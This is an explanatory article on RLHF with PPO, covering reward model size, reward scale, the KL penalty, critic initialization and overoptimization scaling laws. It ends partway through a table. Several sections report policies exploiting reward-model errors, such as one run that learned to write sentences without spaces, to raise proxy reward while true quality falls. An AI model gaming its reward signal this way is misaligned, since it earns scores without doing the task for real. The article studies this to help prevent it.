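# How reward model size and reward scale affect PPO fine-tuning of language models

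## What a reward model does in PPO training, and the two meanings of scale

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. To make it answer questions the way people like, developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever picks the actions. Most of the experiments below train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move it.

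OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for using a reward model in PPO training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on human rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Having people judge every answer the policy samples during training would be impractical, so the reward model scores the answers instead. In the PPO stage, the policy learns about human preferences only through this single score for each answer.

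"Scale" can mean the reward model's parameter count or the numerical spread of the rewards it produces. Below, "size" means parameter count and "reward scale" means spread. Because of how reward models train, it is easy to change both at once by accident.

### From pairs of answers to a score

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. These starting models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The network reads the prompt and the answer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score is its output at the final token, normally a special end-of-text marker. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out, and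 these can be very different from the score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an early OpenAI summarization experiment, gives an example. The reward model's outputs run between about −7 and 0.2 along the summary, but the score is 0.65, its output at the end-of-text marker.

Human labels show which answer won, with no measure of by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns wins into scores. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and takes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ to be

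$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

(Divide top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$ to get the second form.) Training then minimizes the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the choices people actually made. Writing $\Delta$ for the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

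$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

The gap between two answers' scores is the log odds that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance for either answer, while gaps of 1 and 3 correspond to a 73% and a 95% chance for the higher-scoring one.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score doesn't change the gap, because $(r_w + c) - (r_l + c) = r_w - r_l$, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. A reward model whose scores average 100 can therefore fit the data exactly as well as one whose scores average 0. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. So the training data don't determine whether an answer to one prompt should score higher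 than an answer to another. Developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues added a bias so that their human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average, and Huang and colleagues did the same with human-written reference summaries.

Multiplication is a different matter. Double every score and a gap of 1 becomes 2, which means a predicted probability of 88% where it was 73%, and the loss does respond to that. Suppose that for some kind of pair a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer. The average loss is

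$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, that is, when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 73% prefer the first answer the best gap is 1; at 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. If everybody prefers the first answer there is no best gap at all, because the loss keeps falling for as long as the gap widens.

In practice the widening slows down by itself. The gradient of the loss includes a factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and about 0.05 at a gap of 3, so pairs that the network already fits with confidence contribute little. Training is also short, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one pass over the data as common practice. The spread of a reward model's scores therefore reflects how confidently the network fit its pairs before training ended. Cleaner labels, more lopsided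 pairs, more training steps or a more capable network can all widen it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the scores converge to the true reward up to an additive constant. But the error bound becomes much looser as preference probabilities approach 0 or 1, so very large gaps are the least trustworthy part of the scale.

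One might guess from this that larger reward models always have more widely spread scores. The open reproduction gives a mixed answer. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each, and measured them on held-out comparisons:

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Standard deviation of scores | Mean score (± across seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 1.66 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
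| 2.8B | 66.9% | 1.36 | 0.9 ± 2.4 |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 1.91 | 4.8 ± 1.5 |

Accuracy rises steadily with reward model size, while the standard deviation of the scores falls and then rises. The standard deviations seem to pool scores from different prompts. If so, part of each one comes from the arbitrary constant that the loss lets the model add to all of a prompt's scores. The mean score varies a lot between seeds, as expected, because the loss doesn't determine it. Larger score gaps between responses go with higher accuracy, but the relationship doesn't fit the sigmoid curve perfectly, so a gap of 1 from these models doesn't correspond to exactly 73% accuracy.

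Replacing the 2.8B reward model with the 6.9B one and changing nothing else raises accuracy by about two points but, as a side effect, also makes the reward scale 40% larger.

### One PPO step

PPO needs four networks in memory. Training updates the policy and the critic (or value model), which predicts how much reward a partial answer will earn. The reward model and the reference model, a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, stay frozen. Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. both initialize the critic as a copy of the reward model. With this setup, a larger reward model also means a larger critic, so an experiment that changes the reward model's size measures the combined effect of both.

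The reward model takes relatively little compute to run, since it makes a single pass over a finished answer. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed each stage of PPO on Llama 2 models in *OpenRLHF*, a software framework for this kind of training. With 7B models, sampling answers took 56% of the time and updating the weights took 36%. All the scoring passes together took 7%, and their share was about the same at 70B. Unless the reward model is much larger than the policy, the main resource it uses is memory.

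The settings that Huang and colleagues used will do as a running example of a PPO step. The policy reads a batch of 512 prompts, each a Reddit post, and samples a summary of at most 53 tokens for each. The reward model scores every summary. If a summary never reaches its end-of-text marker, the score is undefined, and the training code substitutes a flat −1. (The free constant stops being free at this point. A flat −1 is a penalty when ordinary summaries score around 0, and a prize when they score around −5, which is a good reason for fixing the zero point beforehand.)

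The code then charges the policy for drifting away from the reference model. Each token $y_t$ receives the reward

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developers choose. The last token also gets the reward model's score on top. Summed over an answer and averaged over samples, the log ratios give the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In one summary that the team logged, the final token carries a score of 4.50 and every other token carries only its penalty. Their $\beta$ was 0.05, at which a policy with a KL divergence of 10 pays 0.5. That is less than a third of one standard deviation of the 1B reward model's scores. Whether a given $\beta$ is strict or lax depends entirely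 on the size of the numbers on the other side of the balance.

A score that arrives at the last token doesn't reveal which words earned it, and spreading the credit is the critic's job. At each token the critic outputs $V_t$, its estimate of all the reward still to come. The quantity

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

is positive when things went better at that token than the critic had predicted. PPO usually combines these surprises into an advantage for each token by a method called Generalized Advantage Estimation:

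$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (the usual value of 1 means no discounting), and $\lambda$ sets how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the next surprise, which has little noise but contains all the critic's errors. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the reward collected minus the critic's prediction, which is noisy but much less affected by those errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation, and Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic is trained to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that the policy went on to collect.

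Last comes the update of the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy as it now is, divided by its probability at the moment of sampling. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets more likely until it is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it, and a token with a negative advantage gets less likely until it is 20% less likely. At those limits, the token's gradient drops to zero. Moves in the wrong direction aren't clipped, so later steps can correct them. After four passes over the batch, the policy samples a new one, and the ratios start again from 1. A full run of a million summaries has almost 2,000 batches. The clip only limits movement relative to the policy that sampled the current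 batch, so the policy can move very far from its starting point over the full run, and the KL penalty is the only term that measures change from that starting point.

Later experiments also use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and best-of-n. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so a constant multiplier on the rewards cancels out. Best-of-n involves no training and returns the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled answers, so only the order of the reward model's scores matters.

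### Multiplying the rewards is the same as dividing β

Underneath the machinery, PPO is trying to solve a fairly simple problem: find the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues made the basis of their own method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

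where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the KL term out as an average of log ratios and collect everything under one logarithm. The objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

So the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$. Adding a constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$. The shift therefore doesn't change the best policy, just as it didn't affect the reward model's training.

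Multiplying every reward by $c$ does make a difference, and a very specific one:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,r}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/c}\right).$$

Tripling the rewards at a fixed KL coefficient $\beta$ leads to the same optimum as keeping the original rewards and dividing $\beta$ by three. In general, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. An experiment that varies $\beta$ is therefore also evidence about reward scale, and vice versa.

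If the starting model produces two answers to a prompt equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, then the weights are $e^1 = 2.718$ and $e^0 = 1$. The optimal policy therefore gives the better answer 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. Tripling the rewards changes the weights to $e^3 = 20.1$ and 1, which makes the split 95% to 5% and raises the KL divergence from the starting model from 0.11 to 0.50. The reward model still ranks the two answers in the same order, and its accuracy on any test set is unchanged.

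The 73% matches the Bradley–Terry figure for a gap of 1 because, at $\beta = 1$ and with two answers that start out equally likely, the optimal policy produces the better answer exactly as often as the reward model predicts people will choose it. Real runs use a much smaller $\beta$, which favors the higher-scoring answer much more strongly. At $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the exact optimum almost never produces the lower-scoring answer.

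Real PPO runs do not reach the optimal policy for this objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as only one approximate optimizer for it, and the policy a run produces also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Reward scale and $1/\beta$ are exactly equivalent in their effect on the optimal policy, but only approximately equivalent during training, because in PPO a rescaled reward also passes through the critic's loss and through normalization steps that may partly undo the rescaling.

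### Overoptimization

A reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly, and a policy trained against it will exploit its errors. The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained on, and the gold reward is a separate score that researchers treat as the truth. The gold reward may come from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), it comes from another reward model, usually a much larger one, which also labels the proxy model's training data. Both rewards tend to rise early in training. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward is still rising while the gold reward, or quality as people judge it, falls.

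The formula for the optimal policy is enough to produce this pattern. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses the same kind of closed form to trace true reward against KL divergence for a finite set of answers, and a made-up case with three answers shows the mechanism. Suppose the starting model gives a dull answer 49.5% of the time, a good answer 49.5%, and a garbled one 1%. The gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The proxy gets the first two right but, by mistake, gives the garbled answer a 2. With $\beta = 1$ and every proxy reward multiplied by $c$, the optimal policy earns on average:

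| Multiplier $c$ | Proxy reward (original units) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.75 | −1.25 |

The garbled answer is so rare at first that the proxy's mistake hardly matters, and mild optimization helps. Stronger optimization finds it. The two meanings of scale do different work here. A larger reward model might not make the mistake in the first place, which would change the proxy column and push the turning point further out. A larger reward scale leaves the mistake where it is and moves the policy down the table towards it. (Measured curves of this kind, for real reward models of many sizes, come later.)

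Real training runs can fail in a similar way to the toy example. Two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs did better on the training objective, with a higher total reward even after the KL penalty. But with GPT-3.5 as judge, their summaries beat the human-written references less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to write whole sentences without spaces between words.

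### What counts as an unstable run

"Stable" is a looser word than "overoptimized", and papers use it for several different observations. Zheng and colleagues looked into which measurements actually reveal trouble, by running a plain version of PPO on a 7B model until it went wrong. The reward climbed and the training loss converged smoothly. Neither curve gave any warning, though people and GPT-4 did not find the higher-scoring answers any better. The trouble was visible in the KL divergence from the starting model, in the length of the answers, and in perplexity (roughly, how surprising the policy finds its own text), which fell as the policy settled into a few fixed patterns. Below, an unstable run is one that shows at least one of these:

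- Training collapse: output quality drops suddenly and the run never recovers.
- KL blow-up: the KL divergence from the starting model climbs steeply where a healthy run would level off.
- Runaway length: answers keep growing, often until they hit the length limit. Cut-off answers are unlike anything the reward model saw in training, and Lambert warns that its scores for them become unpredictable.
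- Diverging critic loss: the critic's squared error jumps or refuses to come down, at which point the advantages are mostly noise.

None of these four signs is a perfect test. Zheng and colleagues found that length and perplexity shifted early under every variant of PPO they tried, including those that trained stably, and they suspected a bias in the reward model. Some growth in length is therefore normal, and only growth that doesn't stop signals a problem. A spike in the critic's loss is a sign of trouble, but a smooth loss curve doesn't rule trouble out, because the run that collapsed had smooth loss curves too. A policy can also overoptimize without showing any of the four signs, getting slowly and steadily worse while every training curve looks fine. Detecting this requires a gold reward or a human judge.

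## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2020 to 2022: one small reward model, or one as large as the policy

In early PPO work on language models, researchers did not choose the reward model's size separately from the policy's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI experiment that Huang and colleagues later reproduced, used a policy, reward model and critic with the same number of parameters. By 2022, OpenAI had trained its InstructGPT policies, which had up to 175B parameters, against a single 6B reward model, while Anthropic had trained reward models of up to 52B parameters, the same size as its largest policy.

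### Accuracy gained per doubling

In the summarization experiment, OpenAI's researchers also measured, early on in this line of research, how reward model accuracy grows with size. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. The largest model was a little over six doublings bigger than the smallest, so if the trend held throughout, it was roughly 11 points more accurate.

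On other tasks extra parameters bought much less. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answers questions with the help of a web browser, with reward models of up to 175B. There, doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points and doubling the parameters only about 0.4, with a noisier trend. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to reward models trained on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness:

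$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm. Whatever it is, doubling the data adds about twice as much as doubling the parameters, and the figures below assume a natural logarithm.

| Source | Task | Gain per doubling of comparisons | Gain per doubling of parameters |
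|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| *WebGPT* | Answers with web references | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful conversation | about 1.0 point | about 0.5 points |

The summarization results seem unusual. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple trend fitted the results. They suspected that this was connected to the 6B model that had generated the data. Huang and colleagues' three reward models also gained about two points per doubling of model size on this task. The 1.8 figure is therefore probably right for those summaries but unlikely to predict gains on other tasks well.

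InstructGPT's 6B reward model is almost five doublings smaller than its 175B policy. It would be about 9 points less accurate than a 175B reward model if each doubling adds 1.8 points, but only about 2 points less accurate if each adds 0.4 or 0.5.

### InstructGPT's 6B reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, all with the same 6B reward model and a 6B critic initialized from it. They reported that a 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. Using a reward model and critic of that size would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needs. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". Sharing one reward model also made it easier to compare policies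 of different sizes.

A smaller reward model and critic reduce the number of parameters that PPO has to keep in memory and update. With a 175B policy, the four networks in memory total 362 billion parameters if the reward model and critic are 6B each, and 700 billion if they are 175B each. Training updates only the policy and the critic, which total 181 billion parameters in the first case and 350 billion in the second. With a 1.3B policy, moving from 6B to 175B would have raised the total in memory from under 15 billion to over 350 billion, nearly all of it in the reward model and critic.

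OpenAI's published figures don't show how much more accurate a reward model larger than 6B could have been. In a cross-validation test, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their training group 72.4% of the time, and those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model can sometimes exceed the labelers' agreement rate, because it only has to predict the more popular choice. If every pair of answers split the labelers 84 to 16, two labelers would agree about 73% of the time and a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time, so a larger model might have had 11 points to gain. If the labelers were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement would again be about 73%, but a perfect reward model could do no better than that, so a larger model would have had almost nothing to gain.

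Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT policy's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so training with a 6B reward model can substantially improve a policy 29 times its size. This comparison doesn't show whether a larger reward model would have improved the policy more.

### Why the critic starts as a copy of the reward model

The instability argument is about the critic. A critic must output one number for a partial answer, and a reward model already outputs one for a finished answer, so copying the reward model's weights seems like an easy way to initialize the critic. At the final token, the copied critic's output is exactly right before any KL penalty, because it equals the reward.

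*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, compared critics that started from the reward model with critics that started from the supervised model, the language model before reinforcement learning. Those that started from the reward model had larger losses in the first few PPO iterations, probably because reward model training ignores the outputs at every token before the last. After about 20 iterations they had consistently lower losses, and their policies earned higher rewards. To deal with the early losses, the InternLM2 developers discarded the reward model's output layer and trained the critic for 50 iterations while the policy stayed frozen.

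A bad critic can push PPO in the wrong direction. In the simplest case, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, the advantage of token $t$ is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, $R - V_t$. If typical answers to a prompt earn 0 and the policy samples one that earns 0, a good critic predicts 0 throughout, so every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. A critic that outputs −2 over the first half of the answer gives all those tokens an advantage of +2, and PPO makes them more likely even though they were no better than usual. An error of this size can easily outweigh the real difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. PPO's clip limits how far each batch moves the policy but doesn't correct the direction.

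Errors this large are realistic. The outputs of Huang and colleagues' reward model fell to about −7 partway through a summary. A critic copied from that model without further training would at first assign some token an advantage of more than 7.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced a training failure to this problem. The ByteDance team trained policies that write out long reasoning before answering a math question. A rule-based checker supplied the reward, but the critic started from a reward model, as was usual. That reward model tended to give lower outputs at earlier tokens, where the answer was less complete, so early tokens received inflated advantages. Answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Yuan and colleagues blame the critic because the checker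 did not favor short answers. They trained the critic alone on answers from a fixed policy until its loss was low, and set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets so that the final reward reached early tokens undiminished. The AIME score rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0.

The bias accumulates over the length of the answer, so it is probably milder for a 53-token summary than for pages of reasoning. But Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that training the critic first made PPO more stable on ordinary chat tasks, and they recommended it in place of the usual gradual increase in learning rate. *VAPO* (2025), another recipe for long reasoning, also trains the critic first.

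The PPO runs in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) still start the critic as a copy of the reward model, but this isn't necessary. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) starts the critic from the supervised model with a new output layer and trains it alone for the first 30 steps. With a recipe like this, the reward model can be any size without affecting the critic. OpenAI could in principle have paired a 175B reward model with a 6B critic, which would have added only one forward pass per answer and the memory to hold the weights, but Ouyang and colleagues report no such run.

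OpenAI used 175B reward models for *WebGPT*, a few months before InstructGPT. The system's main versions used best-of-n with a reward model as large as the policy. In the largest, a 175B policy generated 64 answers and a 175B reward model chose the best. Best-of-n has no critic, so it doesn't matter if the reward model would be a poor starting point for one. People preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same policy 68% of the time, compared with 58% for an answer from a policy trained with PPO.

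### Anthropic's test with two reward models

Bai and colleagues trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They wanted to know how far a policy could raise its reward score before the score stopped reflecting human preferences. Having people compare snapshots of the policy throughout training would test this directly, but it is slow and expensive, so they adapted the idea of a held-out test set from ordinary machine learning.

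Anthropic split its preference data, about 140,000 comparisons, into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. PPO then optimized a policy against a reward model from one half (the train model), while a reward model from the other half (the test model) scored the same policy without influencing it. If the policy is improving, both scores should rise together. If it is exploiting quirks that the train model learned from its half of the data, the train score should rise above the test score.

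Bai and colleagues ran the test in two versions. In the 52B runs, policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52B reward model. In the matched runs, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, the researchers subtracted each test model's mean score on held-out samples from the scores it gave.

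Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100 subtracted only 0.1 from the reward, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. InstructGPT's coefficient was 0.02, twenty times as large.

In every run, the train and test scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the train score higher. In the example that Bai and colleagues highlight, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. The gap is milder than overoptimization in the strict sense, since the test score can still be rising while it lags behind the train score. A likely reason for the gap is that a policy gives better answers as it improves, and good answers are harder for the reward model to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model ordered 74% of pairs correctly when the answers came from Anthropic's initial model, but 67% when they came from policies already trained with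 reinforcement learning.

Comparing the matched runs with the 52B runs best shows the effect of reward model size, because only the reward model's size changes at each policy size. Small policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52B test model, but they did better when a 52B model supplied the reward.

Bai and colleagues found that after 200,000 samples, larger test models put more distance between the scores of the different policies. This may be partly because larger reward models are more robust, as they concluded, but it could also reflect a larger reward scale. They subtracted each model's mean score without dividing by the spread of its scores, so a model with a larger reward scale would put more distance between any two policies, and the plot can't distinguish this effect from robustness.

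Bai and colleagues also had to cut some runs short, and found smaller models generally harder to stabilize. They suggest this was because nearly all the preference data came from 52B language models, so a small policy's answers were unlike those its reward model was trained on. Reward model size could also explain the difference.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose nearly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Policies of different sizes trained with the same reward model produced roughly parallel lines.

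They explain the relation between reward and $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ with a series expansion. KL divergence is zero at the starting policy and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there, and a small change of size $\epsilon$ in the policy raises it in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. The starting policy hasn't yet been optimized for reward, so the reward changes in proportion to $\epsilon$. Reward therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

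The formula for the optimal policy from the previous section also supplies the slope. Let $\pi_c$ be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{cr}$, with $c = 1/\beta$, and let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the rewards for the starting policy's answers to a prompt. For small $c$,

$$\text{reward gain} \approx c\,\sigma_r^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma_r^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{reward gain} \approx \sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

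The earlier example with two equally likely answers, worth 1 and 0, had $\sigma_r = 0.5$ and a KL divergence of 0.11 at $\beta = 1$. The approximate and exact gains are both 0.23. If rewards are normally distributed, the relation is exact at any KL divergence. No policy can earn more reward than $\pi_c$ at the same KL divergence, which fits a guess by Bai and colleagues that the straight line may be an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

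The slope is proportional to the reward scale. Doubling every score makes the line twice as steep without making any answer better, so a steeper line for one reward model than for another isn't by itself evidence of better training. The straight line also describes only the proxy reward. (OpenAI's later measurements use $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ too, in a fitted law that includes the gold reward.)

### Weighing the two choices

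OpenAI's finding of "equally strong" policies answers the practical question directly, since it concerns reward models large enough for a developer to seriously consider. But Ouyang and colleagues reported it in a single sentence, with no table, and didn't give the number of runs, the size of the policies or how they judged them. The policies could have differed modestly in quality if they used a human evaluation too small to detect the difference.

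Anthropic's published curves show that reward model size has an effect when the policy is fixed. The effect is clearest at the smallest sizes, where a policy of a few million parameters trains against an equally small reward model, so it is weak evidence about whether a 6B reward model is enough. On their own, the matched runs are even weaker evidence, because the policy and reward model grow together in them.

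The choice of judge also favors the large reward models. The 52B test model had the same architecture and pretraining as the 52B train model, and its comparisons came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so it may well have made some of the same errors. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. For *WebGPT*, OpenAI had used a similar judge, a 175B reward model trained on separate data. It predicted human preferences well except when the policy had been optimized against a reward model with reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's policies had been. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of a later Anthropic policy, its gains were significantly smaller than the reward model predicted. Much of that shortfall came from a difference between the training prompts and real conversations, but the cause of the rest is less clear.

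Both findings can be right. A small reward model's extra mistakes only matter once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point to exploit them, and OpenAI's KL penalty kept its policies much closer to that point than Anthropic's did. Under OpenAI's penalty, 6B and 175B reward models might well lead to similar policies, but in a long run with almost no penalty they could lead to very different ones.

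## OpenAI's measurements with reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

If a small reward model only causes problems once the policy has moved far from its starting point, a fair comparison of reward model sizes has to measure the policy's quality at many distances. Doing this with human judges is very expensive, because detecting the small differences between neighboring points takes many labels. Anthropic's robustness test had used a second reward model as the judge, but that model may have shared some of the first one's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided both problems by treating one particular reward model's scores as the ground truth. They could then measure this "gold" reward at as many points as they liked.

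### A reward model in place of human labelers

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a policy and labeled whichever answer the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two even smaller models that barely beat chance. The labels contain no noise, so an answer that the gold model scores 1.01 is always preferred to one it scores 1.00.

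In the size experiment, the policy always had 1.2B parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy with both PPO and best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward throughout. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so optimization could continue well past the point where the gold reward peaked.

Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, since each model has its own zero point and scale. After the runs, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. They didn't normalize anything during training because they believed the Adam optimizer makes reward scale unimportant for PPO.

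The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from the best-of-n experiment illustrates the problem. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a 12M proxy was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). The gold score doesn't always keep falling on a single question, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one, which was about potholes, got a high gold score. Averages over many questions give smooth curves.

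### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, with separate values for each method. The KL penalty coefficient, also written $\beta$ earlier, is a different quantity and is zero in these runs. If the fitted $\beta$ were 0, gold reward would rise in a straight line with slope $\alpha$. A positive $\beta$ makes the curve flatten and eventually fall.

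Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several functional forms and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes this, but that version extrapolated much worse. The best-of-n formula has better support. They chose it after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10).

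The PPO formula also describes training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted it to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which has the shape of the best-of-n law, fit about as well. The rise and fall therefore seem general, but the exact shape of the fall is less certain.

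### How reward model size moves the peak

For PPO, reward model size affects almost only $\beta$. A single value of $\alpha$ fits proxies of every size, while $\beta$ falls smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count.

To find where gold reward peaks, set the derivative of the PPO law to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

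At this point $\alpha - \beta\log d^*$ equals $\beta$, so the height of the peak is $\beta d^*$. Since $\beta$ is in the denominator of an exponent, a small reduction in it moves the peak a long way. The following table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha = 1$ in both rows:

| $\beta$ | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at KL 1 | At KL 4 | At KL 50 |
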